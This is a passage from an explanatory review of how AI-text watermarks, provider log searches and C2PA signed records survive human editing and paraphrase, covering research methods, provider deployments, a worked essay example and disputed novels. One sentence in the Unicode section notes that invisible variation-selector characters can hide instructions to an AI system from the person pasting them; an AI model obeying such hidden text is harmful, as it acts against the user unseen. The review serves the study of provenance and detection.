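Few similar experiments seem to have followed. The larger collections of human edits, such as Beemo and the one in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, use ordinary AI text without a known watermark, so they can test detectors but not watermarks. Watermark researchers usually simulate editing with software. *Look It Up* (2026), which presents a watermark for short texts, allows changes to 10% of the tokens and explicitly excludes manual rewriting. It argues that a person willing to do that much work could usually get around the watermark by producing a fresh text without one. That is reasonable when the concern is mass-produced spam, but it doesn't apply to a student or journalist who rewrites a draft to improve it.

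Simulated light edits barely lower AUROC, the usual measure of detection. *ByteMark* (2026) deleted 15% of the words at random in one test and inserted the same share of random tokens in another. In both tests, AUROC stayed above 0.95 for the green-list watermark and three of the four others, though *ByteMark* cautions that this doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. Random deletions also imitate human editing poorly, because people tend to concentrate their edits in weak sentences and leave good ones alone. By the pair calculation, that clustering should leave more of the watermark intact.

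*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reviews the published evidence and concludes that watermarks largely survive light edits but that paraphrase substantially weakens them. It stresses that this evidence concerns published methods running on open models. Outsiders can't tell how much editing the watermarks in deployed products withstand, because they don't know how strongly the provider applies the watermark or how it calibrates the detector.

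The deployed watermarks that providers have described also work differently from the green list. Claude's is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google published in 2024 and uses in its Gemini products. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and puts them through a kind of knockout tournament, in which the key determines the winner of each match, instead of giving a fixed bonus to a list of favoured words. Nemecek and colleagues explain that in one of the method's two settings, this leaves the odds of any single response unchanged, so the loss of quality that readers noticed in the Maryland study need not occur.

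The lengths in the table don't apply to SynthID-Text, because its tournaments have several rounds and each token can provide more evidence than a single colour. Edits still affect the seed in the same way. Delbianco and colleagues report that SynthID-Text generally takes its seed from four preceding tokens, so a scattered edit should break about as many groups as in the 33% case.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark may be undetectable in very short passages and in text that has been heavily edited, paraphrased, translated or mixed into other writing, but it gives no figures. Anthropic's detector is now in private preview, and independent researchers and educational organisations are among those eligible to use it. A team with access could repeat the Maryland experiment on text from a current model and include people who only want to improve a draft.

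## Watermark tests built for edited text

The green-list check counts every token in a text, including those an editor has changed, so it needs much more text to detect a watermark after editing. Since 2024, statisticians have designed tests that assume part of the watermark is gone. Most of this work concerns the Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 and OpenAI implemented internally.

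### The Gumbel-max watermark

At each position, the software uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to generate a number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random. The model then writes the token $w$ for which

$$\frac{\log U_w}{P_w}$$

is highest, where $U_w$ is the token's number and $P_w$ is the probability the model gives it. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, and dividing it by a large probability keeps it close to zero, so a likely token can win with a middling number while an unlikely one needs a number close to 1. Over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as it would without a watermark.

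In the library sentence, the model gave "events" a probability of 0.6 after "weekly", "workshops" 0.3 and "talks" 0.1. If their numbers are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the formula gives −0.18, −3.05 and −6.93, so the model writes "events", which has the highest score. The model would have written "talks" instead only if its number had been above 0.98.

The checker regenerates the numbers with the key and doesn't need the model's probabilities. The standard test gives each token a score of $-\log(1-U)$ and adds up the scores. In human text the average score is 1, because a person's word choices don't depend on the numbers. "Events" scores 2.3, but if an editor changes it to "talks", the score drops to 0.69, and the positions just after it lose their signal, as with the green list.

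Predictable text carries little signal because the key has little influence on which token is chosen. A token with probability $1/k$ under the model scores $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$ on average. That is 2.93 for a token with probability one in ten and 1 for a certain token, which is also the average for human text. The position after "weekly" averages about 1.69, and the position after "Barack", where "Obama" is nearly certain, averages about 1.01.

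### The effect of changing 5% of the tokens

For their 2024 paper on human edits, Li and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue 1,000 passages of web text by 400 tokens each, using the Gumbel-max watermark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the standard test detected 87.8% of the unedited texts. It detected 64.7% after software replaced a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms, and 30.2% when the software instead replaced the 5% that carried the strongest watermark signals.

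The watermark is harder to detect in this experiment because the model ran at a temperature of 0.3. A lower temperature makes a model favor its most likely words more strongly. At 0.3, the probability of "events" rises from 60% to 91%, and the average score at that position falls from 1.69 to 1.25. So much of the signal is missing before anyone edits the text, and the same edits would hurt detection less at a temperature of 1.

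The 30.2% is a worst case that ordinary editing is unlikely to reach, since only someone with the key can find the tokens with the strongest signals. But random synonym swaps may understate the damage a human editor does. Improbable words carry the most evidence, so a person who mainly replaces odd word choices would probably weaken the watermark more.

### Treating edited text as signal mixed with noise

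Li and colleagues treat an edited text as a mixture. A share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens still carry the watermark, and the rest no longer do because an editor changed them or the tokens just before them. The checker knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor which tokens still carry it.

Adding up all the scores wastes evidence when few watermarked tokens survive editing. Suppose a text of 400 tokens keeps the watermark in only 12, all with numbers above 0.99. The sum of its scores would be about 55 above the average for human text, where the standard deviation is 20, and about 4 in 1,000 human texts would score at least as high. Counting only the tokens with numbers above 0.99 would give about 16, compared with about 4 in human text. A count that high would occur by chance about 5 times in a million. The other 388 tokens add much less noise to the count than to the sum.

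A checker can't know in advance that 0.99 is the right place to look, and the test that Li and colleagues propose tries many cut-offs. They call it Tr-GoF, for truncated goodness of fit. It has four steps:

1. Subtract each token's number from 1. The result is a p-value, the chance that a human-chosen token would have a number at least that high.
2. For each cut-off $r$, find the share $F(r)$ of tokens whose p-values are at or below $r$. In human text, this share should be close to $r$ itself.
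3. Measure how far $F(r)$ exceeds $r$ and keep the largest excess found at any cut-off. In one version, the measure is equivalent to the z-score $\sqrt{n}\,(F(r)-r)/\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. In the example, it is about 6 at $r = 0.01$.
4. Flag the text if the largest excess is greater than a threshold, which comes from simulations of text without a watermark. Editing AI text doesn't affect this threshold.

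The test is called "truncated" because it leaves out cut-offs at the very smallest p-values. Otherwise, a single token with a p-value of 0.00001 would produce a z-score of nearly 16 in a 400-token text, and about one in 250 human texts of that length would contain such a token by chance.

On the OPT-1.3B texts, Tr-GoF detected more watermarked text than the standard test after both kinds of edit, and its advantage was larger when the software had removed the strongest signals. Li and colleagues describe its performance across all their experiments, which also used LLaMA-family models, as competitive and sometimes superior.

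### How much editing makes detection impossible

Li and colleagues also calculated when detection is possible. They let the text grow to $n$ tokens while each token becomes less useful for detection. The surviving share of the watermark shrinks like $n^{-p}$, so a larger $p$ means heavier editing. The model's total probability for all tokens except the most likely one shrinks like $n^{-q}$, so a larger $q$ means more predictable text.

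If $q + 2p$ is less than 1, Tr-GoF's errors disappear as the text gets longer, although it uses neither the edit share nor the model's probabilities. If $q + 2p$ is more than 1, no test does better than guessing. Tests that add up scores need $q + p$ to be less than 1/2, which is a stricter condition unless $q$ is zero. When $q$ is zero, longer texts are no more predictable than short ones.

In a text of 400 tokens, if the likeliest token has a probability of 91% at each position, as "events" does at a temperature of 0.3, then $q$ is about 0.4. The limit for Tr-GoF is then $p = 0.3$, at which 17% of the watermark survives, and the limit for sums is $p = 0.1$, at which 55% survives. With a watermark that takes its seed from four preceding tokens, scattered edits would reach these limits at about 30% and 11% of the tokens, respectively. These percentages ignore constants that matter in short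 texts, so they don't predict what a checker would find in a real essay.

Most editors don't change a larger share of longer texts. When the edit share stays fixed, both kinds of test detect the watermark once the text is long enough. Li and colleagues prove that the share of texts Tr-GoF misses falls as fast as possible as length increases, and that it falls more slowly for the sums they compared it with. A better test is therefore most useful for short, predictable or heavily edited text.

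### Random edits and full paraphrases

A recent green-list design seems to hold up much better. Diffusion language models fill in the blanks of a text in varying order instead of writing from left to right, so the preceding tokens that normally determine the green list may not exist yet. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands*, Kim, An and Han (2026) solve this by predicting how each token choice will affect its neighbours. With a strong watermark, the test caught at least 96% of unedited responses at a false positive rate of 1%. The AUROC stayed above 0.96 after random deletions, insertions or replacements affecting 20% of the tokens.

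Much of the difference from the OPT-1.3B result comes from how detection was measured. Under the bell-curve estimate used for detectors, an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to catching only about 56% of texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The watermarks also differ in strength, since the green-list bonus changes the model's word probabilities and Gumbel-max doesn't. Neither test used human edits.

Paraphrasing removed most of the signal, lowering the AUROC to between 0.67 and 0.75, which by the same estimate corresponds to catching roughly 4–9% of texts. Kim and colleagues take the seed from two preceding tokens, and they found that this weakened detection even with 20% replacements, where their check caught 6.7 percentage points fewer responses than an earlier design that uses one token.

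### Finding the tokens that still carry a watermark

A teacher with a flagged essay may want to know which parts came from the chatbot. If someone pasted in whole paragraphs, the watermark scores rise above chance level where each one begins and fall back where it ends. Segmentation methods, such as the one in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, look for these changes. They are less suited to a chatbot draft with small corrections throughout, because the surviving watermarked tokens are scattered among the edits.

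*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the scattered case with a method called SPOT. SPOT selects all tokens whose numbers exceed a cut-off and estimates how many it selected by chance. In the 400-token example, 16 tokens had numbers above 0.99 and about 4 would be expected by chance, so about a quarter of the selection would be wrong. SPOT tries many cut-offs and keeps the largest selection whose estimated error is acceptable. In experiments with random replacements, insertions and deletions, its selections overlapped more with the real watermarked tokens than those of two earlier methods did.

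Locating a watermark is harder than detecting one, and Blanchet and colleagues prove that some texts allow detection but not location. Even a few watermarked tokens can be located only if the model had many rare words to choose from, since an improbable word with a very high number is strong evidence on its own. No rule that judges each token by its own number can sort every token correctly into watermarked and unmarked. A check that highlighted words one by one would therefore miss many words the chatbot wrote, highlight some that it didn't, or both.

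*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses nearby tokens to calculate a minimum share of tokens that still carry the watermark in any passage a reader selects. The guarantee holds even if the reader picks the passage because its scores look high, which would make an ordinary estimate too confident.

The SACT watermark test converts each token's number to a score that is equally likely to be positive or negative if the token has no watermark. It uses only the sizes of the scores to find where strong evidence clusters, and gives more weight to tokens in those areas. It saves the signs for the test itself. An unmarked passage should have about as many plus signs as minus signs, so too many plus signs are evidence of a watermark. The test stays valid even if SACT misidentifies the clusters.

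He et al. demonstrated SACT on a made-up review of a database failure. The review combined extracts from a real company's report with three analyses written by the open model Qwen3.5-9B, using a Gumbel-max watermark with a four-token seed. The same model, with the watermark turned off, then revised the analyses and was allowed to change up to 3% of the tokens. The final document had 5,454 tokens, including 2,095 in the AI sections, of which 2,008 still carried a usable signal.

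The model's edits left the watermark in 96% of the text in the AI sections. Evenly scattered edits to 3% of the tokens would have left it in only about 86%, so the model either changed fewer tokens or changed them close together. SACT found the watermark in the document and estimated the minimum share of watermarked text in selected passages, but a person's corrections to an essay would usually be a harder test.

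A minimum estimate of the share of a text that still carries the watermark is also a minimum for the share the AI wrote, but it can be far below the true figure. If a student replaced every fifth word of a chatbot's draft, a watermark with a four-token seed would leave no signal to measure, though the chatbot still wrote 80% of the words.

### A watermark that reveals edits

In most watermark designs, a missing signal could mean that someone edited the text, that the phrase was predictable, or that a human wrote it. Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025) propose a watermark whose gaps show that someone changed the text after the AI wrote it (*Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*).

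In the simplest version, the key divides the vocabulary into groups A and B, and the model alternates between tokens from A and B. The checker slides a short window along the text and looks for breaks in this alternation. If an editor replaces a token from B with one from A, three A's in a row show where the edit was made.

When a watermark alternates between two token groups of equal size, the test can miss an edit by chance. A random replacement belongs to the right group about half the time, and deleting two neighbouring tokens leaves the alternation intact. Xie and colleagues also use a repeating eight-step pattern with four groups, which makes both kinds of edit less likely to be missed.

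They tested replacements, insertions and deletions of one to six tokens in text from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, and report that the method located edits well. False alarms depend on how strictly the model follows the pattern. If the model always follows it, unedited text can't trigger a false alarm, but the model must avoid the best word whenever that word belongs to the wrong group. A weaker preference mostly avoids this problem but leaves breaks in the pattern that editing didn't cause.

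Xie and colleagues address forgery as well as honest revision. If a watermark survives editing, someone could insert a false claim into a chatbot's answer and the provider would appear to have written it. A check that shows where a text has changed could expose the forgery, and it could also help a student show that she reworked an AI draft. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use other kinds of watermark, which don't record where edits were made.

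### Providers that watermark text

A study that the European Commission (2026) released in May lists resilience to editing as one of five requirements for marking text, along with effectiveness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. About 190 organisations, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, have signed the EU code of practice, according to Nemecek and colleagues. Signing doesn't in itself mean that a company watermarks its text.

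#### Google

Google's SynthID-Text, used in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, picks words through tournaments between candidates. The watermark key has no effect when all the candidates are the same word. With two candidates, this happens 46% of the time after "weekly" and almost always after "Barack". SynthID-Text therefore has the same weakness as Gumbel-max on predictable text.

Google tested its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million live responses and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and ordinary answers. Outsiders can't check a Gemini text for the watermark without Google's key. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) says SynthID helps people understand how content "was created and edited". But a text's watermark score is weak evidence about editing, because short or predictable passages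 can also score low.

#### Anthropic

By early December 2026, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models that watermark text, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or two related settings. Researchers, schools, regulators, the police, news media and fact-checkers can apply to use the detector, as can some companies that must check their own output.

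When a person writes the draft and Claude corrects only the grammar, the watermark is only in the corrections, and Anthropic says there may be too few of them for it to be detected. Students who use Claude for proofreading are therefore less likely to be flagged by this check than by the AI detectors in APT-Eval. When Claude translates a person's text, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

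The EU law doesn't require marks on standard editing help such as grammar correction (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic marks that output anyway because it applies the watermark to everything the model writes.

#### Mistral

With Gumbel-max, the same key and prompt always produce the same answer, which is a drawback for a chatbot. Mistral designed its Keyrings watermark to avoid this by choosing among several hidden sets of keys for each request. Its detector, TextOrca, caught 91–95% of 256-token responses at a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than comparable versions of SynthID-Text and OpenAI's watermark. Those rates are for unedited responses, so they don't show how well the watermark can be detected after editing.

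#### OpenAI

OpenAI calls its watermark textGrain. Outside the EU, it is off by default, but business customers can turn it on for text they generate through OpenAI's API. The detector reports only whether it found a watermark, not who the user was. OpenAI's tools for checking images and audio are public, but Rijo reports that the company restricted the text detector because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

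Like Mistral, OpenAI wanted varied answers, so its key shifts the odds of a word without determining the choice. Li, the first author of the Tr-GoF paper and of the textGrain report, gave a Chinese newspaper an example. Suppose a model writing about the weather is equally likely to say "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across keys stays at 50%, but each key leaves a slight pattern.

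OpenAI has published the most useful figures on editing of any of these providers. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan 樊, 2026), the article containing that interview, reports that OpenAI's detector caught 92% of unedited 400-token texts at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and only 17% after they replaced 25%. Light editing of 300-word passages can therefore make a fairly dependable detector miss a third of them.

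Under the bell-curve assumption, about 73% of the signal remains after the 10% change and 37% after the 25% change. Scattered edits would cause roughly these losses if the seed came from the two or three preceding tokens. The same edits would do less harm in a longer document.

A better test may not help much with textGrain. OpenAI's detector adds up the scores of all the tokens, an approach that Li's earlier paper found wasteful for Gumbel-max. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, show that in textGrain's basic setting this simple sum already reaches the limit $p + q = 1/2$, which no test can beat. In the earlier 400-token example, about 55% of the watermark would have to survive, compared with 17% for Gumbel-max. Some improvement is possible on long texts. They propose a test whose rate of missed texts falls faster than the sum's as texts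 get longer, if the edit share stays fixed.

Independent researchers haven't been able to measure this with OpenAI's own detector. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), which compares seven text watermarks, used a copy its authors rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report.

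## Provider logs and signed records after an edit

Unlike detectors and watermarks, log searches and signed records depend on information stored when the AI wrote the text. A log search can usually still find a text after a person changes a few words, but a signed record stops matching its text if even one character changes, unless the editing software signs the new version.

### How a log search finds a text

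Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed searching the provider's logs as a defence against paraphrasing in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The provider's software looks for the stored output most similar to the submitted text and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

They tried two measures of similarity. One compares meaning, by turning each text into a list of numbers as EditLens does. The other compares words. It uses BM25, a standard search-engine formula that gives rare words more weight than common ones, to pick the best match, and then calculates the word overlap

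$$F=\frac{2m}{a+b}$$

where $m$ is the number of words the two texts share and $a$ and $b$ are their lengths. Identical texts score 1. In the library example, the lightly edited sentence shares 17 of its 20 words with the original and scores 0.85. The 30-word paraphrase shares only "the" and "library" and scores 0.08, so a word-based search would miss it. Longer passages are easier, because people and programs that paraphrase them tend to keep names and technical terms.

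### Results on paraphrased text

Krishna and colleagues had three language models answer questions from Reddit in about 300 tokens, then rewrote the answers with Dipper, a paraphrasing model that the Maryland group later used. The table shows how much of the text by GPT2-XL, an early open model, each method caught at a false positive rate of 1%. Krishna and colleagues set Dipper to change roughly 60% of the words in both paraphrases and to also reorder the content in the second.

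| Method | Unedited | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log search by words | 100% | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| Log search by meaning | 100% | 95.6% | 87.7% |
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 71.1% | 55.8% |
| DetectGPT, a probability-based detector | 74.9% | 15.8% | 7.6% |

With Dipper set to change only about 20% of the words, watermark detection still caught 98.9% of the texts and DetectGPT caught 45.7%. Krishna and colleagues give no log-search figure for this setting, but the search presumably does at least as well as after a 60% change.

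Searching the log by words worked better on paraphrases than searching by meaning, because different answers to the same question also have similar meanings. When the log contained answers by all three models to the same questions, the search by words caught 95.2% of the reordered paraphrases, compared with 75.4% for the search by meaning.

The log search did much worse when GPT-3.5 continued passages from Wikipedia. The word-based search caught 58.8% of the paraphrases and 37.4% of the reordered ones, even though the log held only 3,000 texts. This is likely because GPT-3.5 had memorized parts of Wikipedia almost word for word. The human texts in this test were the real continuations, so some would closely resemble the model's output, and keeping false positives at 1% would require a very high threshold.

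#### Larger logs and shorter texts

A larger log is more likely to contain an entry that resembles, by chance, a text the model didn't write. Krishna and colleagues tested this with up to 15 million outputs of a model trained to imitate either books or Wikipedia. As the log grew from 1 million to 15 million entries, the share of paraphrases caught fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia.

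Real logs are far larger. ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month in 2023, which at one answer per visit is about 130 times as many entries. If every further fifteenfold increase lowered the detection rate by another 9.6 points, the search would catch about 63% of the Wikipedia paraphrases in a log of that size. This is only a guess from two measurements. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching only the weeks in which a student could have written the essay, which could avoid much of the loss. They estimate that storing a month of ChatGPT's output would take 5 terabytes, about the capacity of a portable hard disk.

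The search also works poorly on short texts. It caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the text was only 20 tokens long, and the rate began to level off at about 50 tokens. In a log of 2 million entries, it found 86.2% of texts that consisted of half an unedited answer and 94.7% of texts that combined halves of two different answers. When Dipper had paraphrased both halves of a combined text, the search found only 56.1%.

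Repeated paraphrasing makes log search even less accurate. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds cut accuracy by 75%. It notes that after so many rounds the text may no longer have its original meaning, in which case a failed match isn't clearly an error.

All of these experiments used software to change the text. For light editing by people, the overlap formula is the best guide. If a person replaces a fifth of the words in an answer and the new words don't appear in the original, the score is still 0.8, wherever the changes fall.

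### An AI paragraph inside a long human text

In the Maryland group's comparison, log search detected paraphrased AI text at least as well as the green-list watermark did. It did worse than the watermark when AI had written only 25% or 10% of a document of about 1,000 tokens and people had written the rest.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues explain that every added human sentence makes the document less similar to the stored answer. By the overlap formula, a 250-word answer copied unchanged into a 1,000-word document scores 0.4, and a 100-word answer scores 0.18. Unrelated texts of similar length can reach such scores just by sharing words like "the" and "of". More text can therefore make the log search less accurate, whereas the watermark check kept improving as documents got longer.

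A provider could reduce the problem by splitting both the document and the stored answers into paragraphs, but each paragraph adds another chance of a false match. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 1% per paragraph would produce at least one wrong flag in about 8% of human documents with eight paragraphs. A stricter threshold would solve this for lightly edited text, because a paragraph with a few corrections scores far higher than one written independently.

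### False matches, privacy and models without a log

A log search can match text that the AI did not compose. Models can reproduce famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address, and a person's quotation of the address would then match the log. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers also search the model's training data, since the model probably memorised any text found in both places.

Human drafts polished by AI are a more common problem. If a student asks a chatbot to correct her essay, the output the provider stores will almost exactly match the essay she hands in. A search of outputs alone can't distinguish her essay from one the chatbot wrote. But if the provider also kept her request, it can see that her draft came first and what the chatbot changed, which neither a detector nor a watermark can show.

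The same stored conversations create a privacy risk. A person who suspects that someone discussed an illness with a chatbot could submit guesses at the chatbot's answer and see which ones match. Krishna and colleagues recommend that providers limit the service to trusted users such as teachers, cap the number of searches, and return only a yes or a no. Those limits reduce the risk, but a yes-or-no result is harder to contest because an accused student can't see the stored text that her essay supposedly matches.

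Providers may also delete the logs. In 2023, OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for at least 30 days even if the user had opted out of storage. A university couldn't use a log that goes back only 30 days to check an essay from the previous term. Krishna and colleagues argue that AI detection justifies temporarily overriding a user's right under EU privacy law to have data deleted. This is a legal opinion by computer scientists, which would be a weak basis for storing everyone's conversations.

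A person who runs an open model on her own computer leaves no entry in any provider's log, and she can also leave out the watermark. An AI detector is then the only one of these checks that can still work.

### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies set up in 2021. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) describes version 2.3, which dates from January 2026 and has since been followed by version 2.4.

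A program that supports the standard creates a record in four steps:

1. It lists statements about the file, such as which tool made it and when. C2PA's guidance requires the first entry to show whether the program created the file or opened an existing one, and includes a source type for AI output.
2. It calculates a hash of the file, a short string of digits that depends on every byte. This is the "hard binding" between the record and the file.
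3. It bundles the statements and the hash into a claim and signs the claim with the signer's secret key. In the terms of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the statements are assertions, and the whole package is a manifest.
4. It attaches the manifest to the file.

To check a file, a program verifies the signature, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. The signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true.

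Even a small edit gives the text a hash that no longer matches the record. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing "events" to "talks" in the library sentence flips about half of the 256 bits, and so does changing a comma or rewriting the whole text. A failed check therefore shows that the text differs from the one the provider signed, but not by how much. It also doesn't show that the text came from an AI, because anyone could attach the record of one text to another.

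A signed record can survive editing if the editing program supports the standard. The program can keep the old record as an "ingredient", add an entry for its own changes, calculate a new hash and sign the result. The file's history then shows both the AI draft and the later human edits. But the specification sets requirements for the file format, the signing tools and the verifying tools, and leaves developers to decide how to implement them (C2PA, 2025). An essay's history might therefore list every change or only show that someone edited it.

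#### Records in plain text

Copying text out of a file normally leaves its signed record behind, so version 2.3 of the C2PA specification introduced a way to put the record into plain text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three methods in version 2.4. Web pages hold the record, or a link to it, in their code, source code and similar files hold it in a comment, and ordinary text holds it in invisible characters after the last visible one.

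The invisible characters are variation selectors. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes them to select a form of the preceding character, such as the plain or colourful version of a symbol. There are 256 of them, so each can represent one byte of the record. A 5,000-byte record would add 5,000 invisible characters to a paragraph with about 900 visible ones. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for embedding records this way, the specification recommends this method only when no other way of embedding the record is feasible.

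With this method, the record survives copying and pasting only if the person copies the end of the text and every program along the way keeps the invisible characters. If they copy only the last two paragraphs, the record comes with them, but its hash no longer matches because it covers the whole text. The check ignores differences in how computers store accented letters, but a word processor that turns straight quotation marks into curly ones breaks the match even if the user has edited nothing. Encypher, which sells a signing service, advertises that the characters survive copying and pasting, but gives no figures for how often they do.

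The people who maintain Unicode object to the method. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, argue that it uses valid characters in ways the standard does not allow, and suspect that the EU's marking duty may have created the urgency behind it. In January 2026 the Unicode Technical Committee discussed the method's fragility and security and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA (Unicode Consortium, *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186*, 2026).

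*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, March 2026) proposes that software display misplaced selectors as missing characters, which usually appear as empty boxes. The proposal is meant to improve security, because invisible characters can hide instructions to an AI system from the person who pastes them. If software followed it, the paragraph in the example above would end in 5,000 boxes, and most people would delete them. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* revises the wording on these sequences because earlier versions were not completely clear.

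#### Reconnecting a text with its record

C2PA also allows a "soft binding", which links a file to its record through a watermark in the content or a fingerprint calculated from it, so the record can be kept in an online store. In slides from August 2024, C2PA (2024) described how a browser could use an invisible watermark to recover a record that a program had removed from a file.

Using a watermark or fingerprint to recover a signed record suits images better than text. A watermark has to carry an identifier to lead to the right record, but the checks that Anthropic and OpenAI run on text only test whether a watermark is present. A text fingerprint would have to stay nearly the same after a few words change, so that software could find the closest match in the store. This would be a log search over signed records instead of stored answers, with the same problems on short passages and mixed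 texts. The edited text would also still not match the hash in the recovered record. A reader would learn that the text resembles one the provider signed, but would need the stored text to see what had changed.

C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. Since late 2025, C2PA has also run a programme to check that products handle the records correctly. Neither the figure nor the programme measures how often a record is still attached and valid when a text reaches its reader. That depends on all the software the text passes through, including software not built to handle these records.

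### One paragraph in five steps

Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph of 150 words, or about 200 tokens. Its provider uses a green-list watermark with a four-token seed that makes half the tokens green. The provider also keeps a log and appends a signed record in invisible characters. A student pastes the paragraph into an empty document, changes six words, adds 1,050 words of her own and exports the essay as a PDF. Her word processor doesn't support Content Credentials.

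The table gives the watermark's z-score, which has to exceed 4, and the word overlap with the provider's stored answer.

| Step | AI detector | Watermark | Log search | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Generated | Almost certain to flag it | 8.2 | 1.00 | Valid, shows the provider and AI origin |
| 2. Pasted into a document | No change | 8.2 | 1.00 | Valid if the invisible characters survive |
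| 3. Six words changed | Very likely to flag it | 6.7 | 0.96 | No longer matches the text |
| 4. Merged with human text | May find one AI segment | 2.4 for the essay, 6.7 for the paragraph | 0.2 for the essay, 0.96 for the paragraph | No longer matches the text |
| 5. Exported as a PDF | No change | No change | No change | Old record probably lost |

The first row describes ideal conditions. The best commercial detectors rarely miss text of this length generated from a plain prompt, but a real watermark may be weaker than the one in the example.

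Pasting doesn't change the wording, so it can't affect the first three methods. The signed record is the only evidence a student could lose at this step without editing anything, for example by leaving out the end of the paragraph when she copies it.

Six words are 4% of the paragraph. If the changes are scattered, about 82% of the five-token groups survive, which lowers the z-score from 8.2 to 6.7. The log search still matches everything except those six words. No study has measured how a commercial detector responds to exactly this edit, but small changes within sentences didn't lower Pangram's score in the informal trials described earlier. The signed record fails completely, although the AI still wrote 96% of the words.

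Adding human text dilutes the other evidence, even though the AI paragraph itself is unchanged. AI text now makes up 12.5% of the essay, too little for Turnitin to report a score, but Pangram has a reasonable chance of labelling the paragraph correctly. The watermark test and the log search both fail on the whole essay but succeed if the checker examines each paragraph separately. At a threshold of 4, the chance of any false watermark flag across all eight paragraphs is still only about 24 in 100,000. The old record, if it is still there, is now in the middle of a text it doesn't match. If the student had pasted in a second signed paragraph, Encypher's software would also report an error because the text would contain two records.

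A word processor that supported Content Credentials could record the AI paragraph as an ingredient, add the student's changes and sign each new version. Her record would then remain valid at the third and fourth steps. It would also show more than the other three methods, including that she had edited the text, much as a version history would.

The export can also create a misleading record. PDFs can carry Content Credentials, and the export program might support them even though the word processor didn't. It would calculate a new hash and sign a new, valid record. But the program has no information about the chatbot, so the history would begin with the export. A teacher who checked the PDF's record would correctly learn that nobody had altered the file since then, but would find no sign that AI wrote one of the paragraphs.

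## Novels withdrawn in 2026 over suspected AI use

A novel usually reaches an agent or publisher as an ordinary word-processor file with no signed record, and neither can search an AI company's logs. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their watermarks only in 2026, probably too late to help much with books that were already finished. So when three novelists came under suspicion that year, the people deciding about their books had to rely on AI detectors and the authors' own files and statements. All three novelists deny that AI wrote their prose, and nobody has publicly established how any of the books was written.

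An agent sells a novel by sending it to many editors at once, often in several countries. If one editor doubts that the author wrote it, the agent has to decide what to tell the others, and deals already made may collapse.

### Jerry Falade's *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*

In the summer of 2026 Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, won an auction against 13 other publishers for the first novel by Jerry Falade, a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Texas. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) cites The Bookseller, a trade magazine, for this account. Other reports put the deal's value as high as $4 million.

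Falade's agent, Marc Gerald, told The Bookseller that an editor at another publisher raised concerns roughly halfway through submissions. *The $2.5 Million Question*, a newsletter commentary, attributes the editor's doubts to overly symmetrical comparisons and a flatness unusual in a first novel. Gerald's agency, Europa Content, questioned Falade and accepted his denial. By Gerald's account, Falade later gave conflicting answers about AI, and the agency withdrew the book at the end of July.

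Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes the agency's email to publishers, in which the agents wrote that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". They had trusted Falade's assurance that he used no AI in writing or editing the book, but could no longer substantiate it. They did not claim that AI had written any of the book or explain which of his answers had changed.

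Falade denies the accusation and has hired a lawyer. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI for research but not for the writing. He also says that people doubted him partly because he is Black, and that nobody asked him about AI, which contradicts the agents' account. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a commentary, reports that he has time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. It also reports that he did his research with an open model on his own computer, including questions about the chemistry of disposing of a body. If so, no AI company has a log that could confirm or contradict his account.

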